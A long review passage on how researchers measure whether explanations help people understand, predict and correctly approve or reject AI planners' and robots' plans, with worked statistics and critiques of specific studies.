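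Eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games took part in the study. For the prediction task, they answered one set of questions with the causal explanation and a different set in a control condition. With the causal explanation, they saw the current board and its local model but could not look back at earlier states of the game. In the control condition, they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's output.

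Participants answered 8 out of 8 questions correctly with the local causal model and 4 out of 8 in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory and note that the study was too small for a statistically powered comparison. The totals suggest that each person answered one question per condition. If so, four people were right both times and four were right only with the causal model. Even if the two conditions were equally helpful, all four would do better in the same condition about one time in eight. The result is encouraging but weak, even before considering the questions themselves.

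One of the sample questions asks which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A participant with the local model might answer by following an arrow from the enemy's heavy units. Answering this way shows that the graph is readable and informative, but it is easier than predicting the agent from a general understanding of its strategy. The control condition also provided different information, so the study does not isolate the effect of adding a causal explanation.

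No participants made predictions using the global graph alone, so only the ratings compare the two levels of detail. When participants rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation contained enough information, the global graph averaged 3.75 and the local model 4.38. One participant wanted the global graph to show the direction of the effects. Because there were only eight participants and all of them saw both explanations, the ratings are at most a reason to test the two levels against each other.

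The extra detail also caused some confusion. The local model had negative arrows in both directions between friendly heavy units and friendly ranged units. One expert at first took this for a contradiction and needed a researcher's help to understand it as a trade-off in what the agent could build. The same two arrows disappeared from the global graph when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 95% to 99%, so they rested on weaker evidence than the arrows that remained.

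## Which measures show that someone understands a planner?

Researchers mostly test understanding by asking people to predict what the planner will do, find errors in its plans, or rate their own understanding. People can do well on any of these without understanding the planner. They can predict an obvious move because they know the game, so the perfect prediction score of the eight strategy-game experts may only mean that the questions were easy. They can also catch every faulty plan by rejecting all plans, or overrate their own understanding on a questionnaire.

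Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, recommend measuring understanding with more than one method. They cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of how it worked.

### When almost everyone is right or wrong

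A prediction test can't compare explanations if almost everyone gets the questions wrong (a floor effect) or right (a ceiling effect). The tank experiment had both problems. Some of its 14 decisions were easy to predict without any explanation, and on others no group did better than chance.

Floor effects become more likely as the number of possible actions grows. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, ran a study with 86 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science. The game was a larger relative of noughts and crosses, played on a board of 36 squares, in which four in a row wins. (One passage in the paper gives 144 possible moves, but only by multiplying the 36 squares by the length of a winning row.)

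The agent estimated its chances of winning, losing and drawing for every square. One explanation showed the resulting scores as a timeline for the whole board, another as a small chart for each square, and a third as a list from best to worst. Each of the eight groups saw a different combination of explanations, from none to all three. Participants watched the agent play, then predicted four of its moves.

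| Prediction | Correct answers out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 |

Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups when they marked each answer as right or wrong. Random guessing among the free squares would produce about three correct answers on each prediction. The groups averaged about 11 people, so an explanation that doubled the success rate on the second prediction would add less than half a correct answer per group. On the fourth prediction, the agent had a winning move that nearly everyone saw, so no explanation could have improved the result much.

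But people were not guessing at random on the second and third predictions. On the third, 44.2% chose the square that the agent took one move later to win the game. They had apparently seen the line the agent was building but got the order wrong. Marking their answers wrong doesn't distinguish them from people who picked an irrelevant corner.

### Partial credit for near misses

Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit according to the agent's own evaluation of the moves. Their first score, loss in value, is the difference between the agent's value for the move it made and its value for the move the person predicted:

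loss in value = *V*(agent's move) − *V*(predicted move).

Loss in rank is instead the number of places the predicted move falls below the agent's choice when all moves are ranked by value. A correct prediction scores zero on both measures, and higher scores are worse.

At the first decision in the tank game, the agent's values for its four possible targets were 31, −28, −284 and −313. A participant's scores would be:

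| Predicted target | Agent's value | Right or wrong | Loss in rank | Loss in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | 31 | Right | 0 | 31 − 31 = 0 |
| Second best | −28 | Wrong | 1 | 31 − (−28) = 59 |
| Third best | −284 | Wrong | 2 | 31 − (−284) = 315 |
| Worst | −313 | Wrong | 3 | 31 − (−313) = 344 |

The gap between the second and third targets is 256 points, more than four times the gap between the first and second. Under loss in value, someone who predicted the second-best target therefore scores much better than someone who predicted the third. Loss in rank counts every step equally. It is the safer choice when an agent's values have no clear meaning, or when a few decisions with very large gaps would dominate the total.

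The third score, rank overlap, compares the agent's ranking of the moves with a ranking based on how many people in a group predicted each move. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to agreement at the top. Koujalgi and colleagues modified an existing formula because it gave only 0.57 to a group whose members had all predicted correctly. Their version gives that group 1. Rank overlap produces a single number for a whole group, so it doesn't show how much individuals vary, which researchers need to know for the usual significance tests.

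All three scores are based on the assumption that a wrong prediction is nearly right if the agent values the predicted move highly. But someone who ignores the explanations and looks for a strong move will often choose one that a good agent also ranks highly, so partial credit can reward knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. An agent's values can also be wrong, as the tank agent's were when they included losses it would never suffer.

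The scores also require an agent that evaluates the moves it rejects. If a planner reports only its chosen action, researchers can mark a prediction only as right or wrong. A route planner could instead calculate the cost of the best route that begins with the predicted action.

Partial credit cannot remove every floor or ceiling effect. When the researchers converted ranks into letter grades for the board game, scores on the second and third predictions moved from the floor to the ceiling because most people now received high marks. Only scores on the first prediction were well spread out. It is also better to start with informative questions, such as situations where the agent's move differs from a competent player's.

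### One significant result among several tests

In the board game, loss in rank differed significantly between the eight groups only on the first prediction (p = .0423). On that prediction, people who saw both the chart for each square and the list from best to worst predicted moves that were on average 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for people without explanations and between 5.1 and 9.6 for the other groups. When Koujalgi and colleagues removed the group that saw both the chart and the list, the difference among the remaining seven was no longer significant (p = .681).

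This could be a case of too much information making predictions worse, but the evidence is weak. A significance threshold of .05 accepts a false alarm in one test out of 20 when there is no real difference. With four independent tests, one for each prediction, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

Testing both loss in rank and loss in value adds further chances of a false positive. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about .17 even if only four are counted. In the finding's favour, the first prediction was the only one with enough spread to reveal a difference, but the researchers could see this only after collecting the data.

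Removing the group does not make the result more secure either, because taking away the most extreme of eight groups will usually make the rest look more alike, whether or not that group differed by chance. The pattern is also odd for an overload effect, since people who saw all three explanations had the same two displays plus another one, yet lost only 6.8 places on average. The group that did badly on the first prediction was also unremarkable on the other three. A new study that named this comparison in advance would be a much better test.

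Koujalgi and colleagues also re-scored the predictions from the tank experiment by adding up each person's losses over all 14 decisions. They again found no significant differences between the groups, whether they measured loss by rank (p = .59) or by value (p = .87). So the lack of a general benefit in that experiment was not just a result of marking near misses as wrong.

As Anderson and colleagues warned, totals can hide benefits in particular situations. Koujalgi and colleagues calculated rank overlap separately for each decision. The group with both explanations had the best or joint-best score at 10 decision points, compared with 8 for the group with no explanations. All four groups tied at five of those points, so the advantage is very small.

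### Telling faulty plans from sound ones

Finding errors is closer than prediction to the job of someone who has to approve a plan. It needs careful scoring, though, because some people object more readily than others. If every plan in a test were faulty, someone who rejected them all would get a perfect score.

Suppose that two groups of people each judge 10 faulty plans and 10 sound ones. One group reads terse explanations and the other reads detailed ones. Flagging a faulty plan is a hit, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The invented results for a typical reader in each group are:

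| | Terse | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Plans approved | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

People had more hits with the terse explanations than with the detailed ones, but also more false alarms, so each measure alone would favor a different kind of explanation. Both measures depend on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty plans from sound ones, and on response bias, which is how readily they flag plans of either kind. Signal detection theory separates the two.

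The theory supposes that every plan produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Faulty plans produce more on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader flags a plan when their suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of plan, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

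The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. For the two groups:

- Terse: *d*′ = *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.2) = 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.10
- Detailed: *d*′ = *z*(0.4) − *z*(0.1) = −0.253 + 1.282 ≈ 1.03

A *d*′ of zero would mean that the reader couldn't tell the plans apart at all. The two groups here are almost equally sensitive, and a difference of 0.07 is far too small to take seriously with 20 judgements per person. Response bias is the position of the threshold:

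*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Response bias, where positive values mean a tendency to approve, is 0.29 for the terse group and 0.77 for the detailed group. The detailed explanations therefore made readers more willing to approve plans without making them better at telling faulty plans from sound ones. If the detailed group kept its sensitivity but became as willing to object as the terse group, it would flag about 5.9 faulty plans and 2.1 sound ones, almost exactly as many as the terse group did.

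Whether this greater willingness to approve is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When a missed fault could injure someone, a reader should object on slight suspicion. When faults are rare and easy to fix, constant false alarms may be worse than missed ones. Sensitivity is the more useful measure of whether an explanation has improved someone's judgement, because greater sensitivity lets a reader make fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other.

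Floor and ceiling effects are also a problem here. If a reader never flags a sound plan, the false-alarm rate is zero and *z* is infinite. Researchers often add half a flag and one plan to each count to avoid this, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11. But the result then depends heavily on the correction, so it is better to include plans that are harder to judge.

Researchers cannot calculate sensitivity in some error-finding studies. The StarCraft II bug-finding experiment, for example, had no fixed number of sound items from which to work out a false-alarm rate. Even with a full set of plans, a person may correctly reject a faulty plan for the wrong reason. Someone might reject the delivery robot's plan because the west corridor looks too long, without noticing the problem with the gripper. Researchers can detect this by asking people to mark the faulty step and describe the fault.

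### Questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and workload

Asking people to rate their own understanding is easier than giving them either kind of test. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which people feel that they understand the system. Their satisfaction scale has eight statements, which people rate from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The statements cover whether people understand the explanation and whether it is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. They also cover whether it shows people how to use the system and how accurate the system is, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system.

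The scale may favour longer explanations, because it has statements about whether there is enough detail but none about whether there is too much. The first draft had a ninth statement, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", but Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the 35 people who reviewed the draft found it confusing.

To check that the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones, the researchers had eight volunteers rate examples of each. The volunteers rated the good ones higher, but the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained both irrelevant details and false statements, so the check provides little evidence of how people would rate a short, sound explanation. The scale is still used, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

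The matching trust scale also has eight statements. They cover confidence in the system, predictability, reliability, safety, speed, wariness, whether the system does better than a human novice, and whether the person likes using it for decisions. Agreeing with the wariness statement lowers the score. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the scale is reliable because its statements resemble those in older, tested scales.

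A higher trust score isn't necessarily better, because someone who has learned that a planner makes mistakes should disagree with one of the statements used to measure trust, "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, which would show whether it falls after a failure and recovers as people learn where the system works. To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers also need to record when people accept and reject the system's output.

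Workload is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the questionnaire from the tank study. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA, the overall score is a weighted average of ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. To set the weights, people compare the six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the weights add up to 15.

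For example, a person reading a long plan might give these ratings out of 100, with high numbers for performance meaning that they felt they had done badly:

| | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Time pressure | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
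| **Total** | | **15** | **850** |

The weighted score is 850 ÷ 15, or about 57. Some researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is about 42. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way. The physical demand rating lowers the plain average even though it has nothing to do with reading a plan, so for plan explanations the mental demand rating may be more informative than the total.

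The NASA-TLX questionnaire is widely used but has weaknesses. The HRI Scale Database's entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives it 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales. It also measures how hard a task felt, so it can miss effort that people don't notice or don't mention. Time taken and performance on a second task can show that effort.

### When ratings and performance disagree

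Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested forward prediction and self-report against people's performance on a real decision. The decision was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI answered this question for each of 24 photographs and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

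In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would answer. This is a "proxy" task, because in practice people would use such a system to help them decide rather than predict its answer. In the second experiment, different people made the decision themselves. The 65 who received explanations saw each of the two kinds for half of the photographs.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
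|---|---|---|
| Predicting the system: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the system: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Making the decision: correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Making the decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The study found no difference in performance between the explanations on the prediction task. But when people made the decision themselves, they corrected the system's mistakes significantly more often if the explanation showed similar plates than if it listed ingredients (p = .01). They still trusted the system more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. A designer who relied on users' preferences would therefore have chosen the explanation that led people to correct fewer mistakes.

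These results can also be read using signal detection, where rejecting a wrong answer is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a sensitivity of 1.10 and a response bias of 0.22 with similar plates, compared with 0.83 and 0.46 with ingredients. The ingredient lists seem to have made people somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and more willing to agree. Calculating from averages can distort these figures, so they are only an indication.

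The trust ratings also reversed between the two experiments. People who predicted the system's output trusted it more when the explanation showed similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to make a prediction but can ignore it when making a decision. When 11 people later made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

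The researchers repeated both online experiments and obtained the same main results. But each judgement concerned a single photograph, with no sequence of actions, and the two explanations differed more in kind than in amount of detail. The study shows that prediction scores and ratings can fail to identify the more useful explanation, but it doesn't show how often this happens with plans.

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (May 2026), Zhou, Besch and colleagues found closer agreement between ratings and performance in a task with many steps. They asked 50 people to write directions for finding treasure on 24 maps. A language model translated each set into guidance for a simulated traveller, and the researchers ranked the sets by how well the traveller did. They then selected a good, a medium and a bad set for each map.

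Another 50 people, who could see the whole map, rated how helpful the directions were. A further 150 followed the directions while seeing only the area around them. With each step up in the quality of the directions, ratings rose by about 18 points and paths became an average of 3.65 moves shorter. The ratings rose consistently, but the improvement in path length varied between maps.

The difference may be partly due to another floor effect. On some maps, people may have been able to find the treasure quickly even with poor directions, which left little room for improvement. Another possible reason is that only the people who rated the directions could check them against the full map. Different people rated and followed the directions, so the study cannot show whether someone who found a set of directions helpful would also have followed it well.

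The directions explained a route for a person to follow. They varied in quality, but the researchers did not control how detailed they were. Length hardly predicted the ratings once the researchers accounted for the simulated traveller's results, so the raters did not simply prefer short or long directions.

Self-report is still the most direct evidence of what people want from an explanation, how hard they find it to read and whether they think something is missing. This matters because people may stop reading an explanation they find tiring, even if it would help them. Ratings can also help researchers identify promising explanations to test properly, as Zhou and colleagues' average results suggest. But ratings cannot establish that a person understands a planner or trusts it only when it is right.

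Ratings are more informative when researchers can compare them with the accuracy of people's predictions. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with every prediction. If people are usually right when they say they are sure and usually wrong when they say they are guessing, they know the limits of their own understanding. An explanation that raises confidence without improving predictions may be making people overconfident, even if every reader is satisfied with it.

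## Can a short explanation replace a full one when people judge a robot's plan?

A sound plan can look wrong to someone whose map is out of date. To explain the plan, the robot may only need to correct the map, and perhaps only part of it. In an approach called model reconciliation, a program can work out which corrections would change the person's judgement of the plan and leave out the rest. In the main test of these shorter explanations, people usually judged the plans correctly. But every plan in that test would have worked, so the task was easier than a real supervisor's, which includes spotting plans that would fail.

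### Three ways to correct a map

Suppose that a robot is searching a building after an earthquake, and a supervisor outside has a map from before the disaster. The earthquake has blocked two routes to the room the robot must reach, and opened another by bringing down a wall. In this invented example, the routes are:

| Route | Length | Supervisor's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| East corridor | 5 | Open | Blocked |
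| West corridor | 8 | Blocked | Open |
| Basement passage | 12 | Open | Blocked |

The robot plans to take the west corridor. The supervisor thinks this is impossible and expects it to take the east corridor. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare three explanations that the robot could give:

- The full list gives every difference between the two maps. The supervisor can then see that the plan will work and that it is optimal, meaning that no other plan costs less.
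- The plan-only list gives the differences that affect actions in the plan. Here it has one entry, that the west corridor is open. The supervisor can see that the plan will work, but the east corridor still looks open and shorter.
- The smallest complete list gives the fewest differences that make the plan optimal on the supervisor's map. Here it has two entries, that the west corridor is open and the east corridor is blocked. The supervisor still believes that the basement passage is open, but it is too long to matter.

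If π is the robot's plan, *M*′ is the supervisor's corrected map and *C* is the cost of a plan on that map, an explanation is complete when

*C*(π, *M*′) = min *C*(π′, *M*′),

where π′ ranges over all possible plans. With the smallest complete list, the robot's plan costs 8 and the cheapest plan on the supervisor's map also costs 8. With the plan-only list, the cheapest plan on that map costs 5, so the explanation is incomplete. The plan-only list is shorter in this example because it guarantees less.

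A smallest complete list can also stop being enough once the robot explains something else. Suppose the robot later mentions a new opening that cuts the basement route to 6. The supervisor, who never heard that the basement is blocked, would think the west corridor had been a poor choice. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a fourth kind of explanation that stays valid whatever the robot explains later, but they did not test it.

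To find the smallest complete list, the robot has to know what is on the supervisor's map. The researchers supplied both maps in their experiments, so they did not test what happens when a robot guesses wrongly about a person's beliefs.

### What people include when they explain a plan

In the first of two studies by Chakraborti and colleagues, students took the robot's place and each explained 12 plans. They saw an accurate map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map, and explained the plan by marking corrections on the faulty map.

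The researchers asked 12 people to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and optimal, and most gave the full list. Another 10 people got the same instructions but were also told to use as little information as they thought necessary, and they mostly gave the smallest complete list. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group mostly gave the full list because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

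People can therefore pick out the corrections that matter when asked to be brief. But the participants could see both maps, whereas the person receiving an explanation sees only one. The study also measured what participants chose to write, and nobody had to judge a plan from their explanations.

### Judging plans on 12 maps

The second study put 27 participants in the supervisor's position. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and could pay to see corrections to their own map. They then said whether the plan was optimal or merely workable, or passed to the next map. The points were:

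| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct judgement | +50 |
| Wrong judgement | −20 |
| Request for an explanation | −5 |
| Pass | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that could not work | −400 |

Participants received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 more. Someone who requested every explanation and judged every plan correctly would score 12 × (50 − 5) = 540, exactly enough for the full bonus. Each explanation deducted 5 points, and a correct judgement was worth 70 points more than a wrong one. Requesting an explanation therefore raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by only slightly more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points.

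On six of the maps, everyone saw the robot's optimal plan, and anyone who asked for an explanation got one of the three lists at random. On the other six, some participants saw a suboptimal plan that needed a shorter explanation or none.

Most people who requested an explanation then made the correct judgement, whichever list they saw. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that correcting a person's model is a workable way to show that a plan is correct and optimal.

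However, all of the plans were valid, despite the threat of a 400-point penalty. After a full list or a smallest complete list, the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who ignored the corrections and always gave that answer would have had a perfect score with both kinds of list. The study therefore can't show whether a short explanation helps people reject a plan that will fail.

The results for the plan-only list are better evidence that people used the corrections. On four or five maps (the paper gives both numbers), this list did not prove that the plan was optimal, and the researchers counted "workable" as the correct answer, which participants usually gave. But the robot's plan was optimal, so people who reasoned correctly from the list reached a false conclusion. In the earthquake example, a supervisor who reasoned this way might overrule the robot and send it down the blocked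 east corridor.

The study was also too small to show that the three lists work equally well, and the paper reports no statistical test comparing them. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% would require about 200 independent judgements for each list. Twenty-seven people judging 12 maps make only 324 judgements in total, and judgements by the same person are not independent. The paper also mentions 382 cases in which a plan needed explaining, more than the 324 that 27 people could have produced.

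The maps also had so few differences that the full list was unlikely to overload anyone. The smallest complete lists averaged 2.5 corrections, and the researchers describe the full lists as not too large. They did not report workload or reading time for each list. A building with 50 differences would be a much better test of whether leaving some out of the explanation helps.

A robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing the plan its supervisor already expects. Participants asked for explanations of these plans much less often, though still about a third of the time. However, the expected plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the optimal ones.

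### Explaining only the critical steps

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, shortened explanations differently. Their method ignores what the person already believes and keeps the steps where the robot's choice makes the most difference. A position on the route is critical if

(value of the worst action) − (value of the best action) > α,

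where the value is the expected distance still to travel and α is a threshold set by the designer. In one example, the robot can move east and expect to travel another 5.7 squares, or south and expect to travel 9.7. The difference is 4, so with a threshold of zero the position is critical. The example route has seven actions, of which the short explanation describes four and adds that all other decisions lead to equivalent routes.

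The researchers showed 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk three maps with a route on each. Each route had seven explanation conditions, including no explanation, a description of every action, and a description of only the critical actions. On five-point scales, people rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct.

Describing only the critical actions saved time compared with describing the whole route, but people rated their understanding and trust lower. When they chose between the two, 57.7% preferred the whole route and 26.3% preferred the critical actions.

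It is less clear that people understood less. They did not have to predict an action or find a mistake, and Chen and colleagues inferred the reduction in effort from the time people spent answering questions. The map already showed the route, so the longer text may have seemed more informative without telling people much new. Chen and colleagues suggest that this apparent extra support explains the higher trust.

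The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The researchers tested for an overall difference among seven conditions, one of which gave no explanation. They do not report a separate test comparing the whole route with the critical actions. They also treated 2,100 ratings from 100 people as independent.

Reasons seemed to help more than extra steps. People rated their understanding and trust higher when a single action was described with a reason, that it led to the shortest route, than when it was described alone. Adding reasons to the critical actions also raised trust above the average for explanations without reasons, and people still needed much less time than they did for the whole route. The paper is inconsistent about whether adding reasons to the critical actions improved understanding.

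These findings are compatible with those of Chakraborti and colleagues. A smallest complete list includes everything the person needs in order to see that the plan is optimal. A list of critical actions may omit some of this, because the step that puzzles the person may be one the robot ranks as minor. People may also judge a plan correctly from a short explanation and still feel that they have missed something.

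### Giving each fact when it is needed

A long explanation can be easier to use if it arrives in parts. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simulated Mars rover. Participants supervised the rover through 30 actions and marked each as questionable or not. The researchers inserted two random actions into the plan. They also hid some facts from participants, such as the need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture, so some sensible actions looked strange without an explanation. They gave participants spatial puzzles to keep them busy at the same time.

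One group received the smallest complete explanation before the rover started. Another received the same explanation split at random into parts and spread evenly over the plan. Three more groups received facts as they became relevant to the rover's actions, under slightly different rules. Each group had 30 people, and the researchers kept only participants who flagged both random actions.

| Explanation | People who flagged both random actions | Average actions flagged | Accuracy |
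|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 of 30 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Parts split at random, evenly spread | 19 of 30 | 8.8 | 75% |
| Parts when relevant (three groups) | 20, 18 and 18 of 30 | 5.3, 5.3 and 4.9 | 86%, 85% and 87% |

Only two actions deserved to be flagged, so people who received facts when they were relevant raised about three false alarms each, compared with about five for people who received everything at the start. The differences in flags and accuracy were significant (p < .001), and the first group also reported a lower workload (p = .0068). Timing mattered more than length here. The explanations given at relevant times contained six, five and three facts, compared with five in the explanation given at the start, and people who received the explanation in randomly split parts were less accurate than people who received it all at once.

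The researchers interpret fewer flags as greater trust in the robot. That trust was mostly warranted, because the extra flags were mistakes. But the exclusions obscure the fact that about 62% of people with well-timed explanations caught both random actions, almost the same as the 63% in the other two groups. Better timing seems to have reduced objections to sound actions without helping people find the bad ones.

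The order of the facts may also matter. In *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), participants planned an escape from a damaged nuclear plant after hearing, one at a time, which locations were dangerous. One group heard the warnings in an order that the researchers' program had learned from other people's explanations. This order tended to avoid sudden changes in the route a listener would plan. Other groups heard the warnings in random order or in order of distance from the start.

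| Order of warnings | Correct plans | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 58.4 |

The learned order was significantly better on workload, measured as a weighted NASA-TLX total without the performance rating. The evidence about accuracy is much weaker, because the learned order would beat the random one by this much about one time in seven even if order made no difference. The distance group had only 12 people. The researchers used only 87 of the 163 responses, excluding people who failed a comprehension check or took longer than four minutes. These exclusions could have removed some of the people who found an explanation hardest to follow.

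### Starting with the general cause

Another way to shorten an explanation is to group related facts. After an earthquake, a power cut might lock a door and stop the lift. A robot could first report only the power cut, then describe its effects if the person is still puzzled.

In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) compared this approach with the two earlier methods, one that spread facts over the plan and one that arranged them in a learned order. Participants played someone trapped in a damaged building, predicted the robot's next action after each explanation, and said whether its behaviour matched their expectations. The researchers had inserted random actions, making 3 of the 36 questionable.

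| Explanation | Average number of explanations | Actions questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General causes first | 4.3 | 3.2 | 94% |
| Details spread over the plan | 9.3 | 4.7 | 87% |
| Details in a learned order | 9.0 | 7.2 | 78% |

People who received general causes first also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure. This is the most favourable result for abstraction among these studies, because people given the shorter version made better judgements with less effort.

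The 94% accuracy figure needs caution, however, because the paper describes it as two different measures. The table presents it as accuracy in judging the plan, but the text describes it as the share of human responses that the method matched (51 out of 54). The paper also doesn't break down the 54 usable responses by type of explanation. The number of questioned actions is easier to interpret, but an average close to three doesn't prove that people questioned the right three.

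The best level of abstraction presumably depends on what the person already knows. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to base before observing a sandstorm. An ordinary operator might need to hear that it is collecting a new battery pack, while the rover's lead designer might need only the number of the pack it is carrying. An operator may be unaware of several battery and storage limits but need to hear about only the one that rules out the plan they expected.

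It is plausible that people judge plans better when an explanation matches their expertise, but the evaluation provides no evidence of this. It used standard planning problems to test how efficiently a computer could find such explanations. A suitable experiment would give experts and novices both the expert and novice versions and check whether each group judges plans best with the version meant for it.

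### Words alone or words with pictures

An explanation can also be hard to use because of its format. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) gave people a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes but misled them about one fact. Some believed that planes could fly between any two locations, and others had the wrong starting place for the package. After making a plan, participants received a correction in text, with or without pictures. The pictures showed the state of the world at each step and highlighted where the participant's plan went wrong.

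The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the 169 who had made a valid plan from the misleading information and passed the attention checks.

| | Text with pictures | Text alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | .022 |
| People who corrected their plan | 60 of 86 | 52 of 83 | .41 |
| Average time to correct it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | .48 |

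People understood the correction better with pictures, but it is uncertain whether pictures helped them fix their plans. They did 7 percentage points better at this with pictures, though the data are compatible with anything from 7 points worse to 21 points better. The result for understanding is also in some doubt, because the paper reports that test with 193 people when only 169 were in the analysis.

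The pictures may have helped because they showed where the error was in the participant's own plan, so they added information as well as changing the format. Either way, a poor result with a text explanation doesn't show that the text had too much or too little detail.

Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still failed to correct their plans. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing mistakes. These people may also have understood what was wrong but been unable to work out a new plan, particularly since the researchers had by then switched off the button that tested plans for errors.

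## Do an agent's stated reasons help operators reject bad plans?

The study of robot routes and outdated maps included no plans that would fail. In experiments with supervisors of unmanned vehicles, the agent sometimes recommends bad plans. Its reasons usually help people accept the good ones. When given the agent's reasons, people rejected more bad plans in one influential study, about the same number in a later one, and fewer in another.

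The agent typically recommends plan A and offers plan B as an alternative. The operator either accepts plan A or rejects it by choosing plan B. Researchers in this field call accepting a good plan a "hit", but in error-finding tests a "hit" means catching a fault. This section therefore uses the terms "correct acceptance" and "correct rejection".

### Three levels of information

Many of these experiments use a model that the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on a theory of situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Their model divides the information an agent can give its operator into three corresponding levels:

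- Level 1 is the current plan, including the agent's state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints the agent considered.
- Level 3 is the projected outcome, including the chance of success and any uncertainty about it.

The table shows one recommendation at each level. The plan is invented. The other rows paraphrase messages from a base-defence experiment, as quoted in Bhaskara's (2017) review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

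| Level | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Send Hawk, an aircraft, and Panther, a ground vehicle, to search for the man. |
| 2. Reasoning | Hawk is the fastest aircraft. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both are good at searching where visibility is poor. |
| 3. Projected outcome | Hawk should arrive first. Panther should move quickly on the base road. |
| 3. Uncertainty | It is uncertain how long the search will take. The agent assumes that it will be short. |

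An operator who has just heard that the base road is closed could read the first two levels carefully and still accept a plan that will fail, because only the projected outcome mentions the road. If the man might be hard to find, the last line is the useful one.

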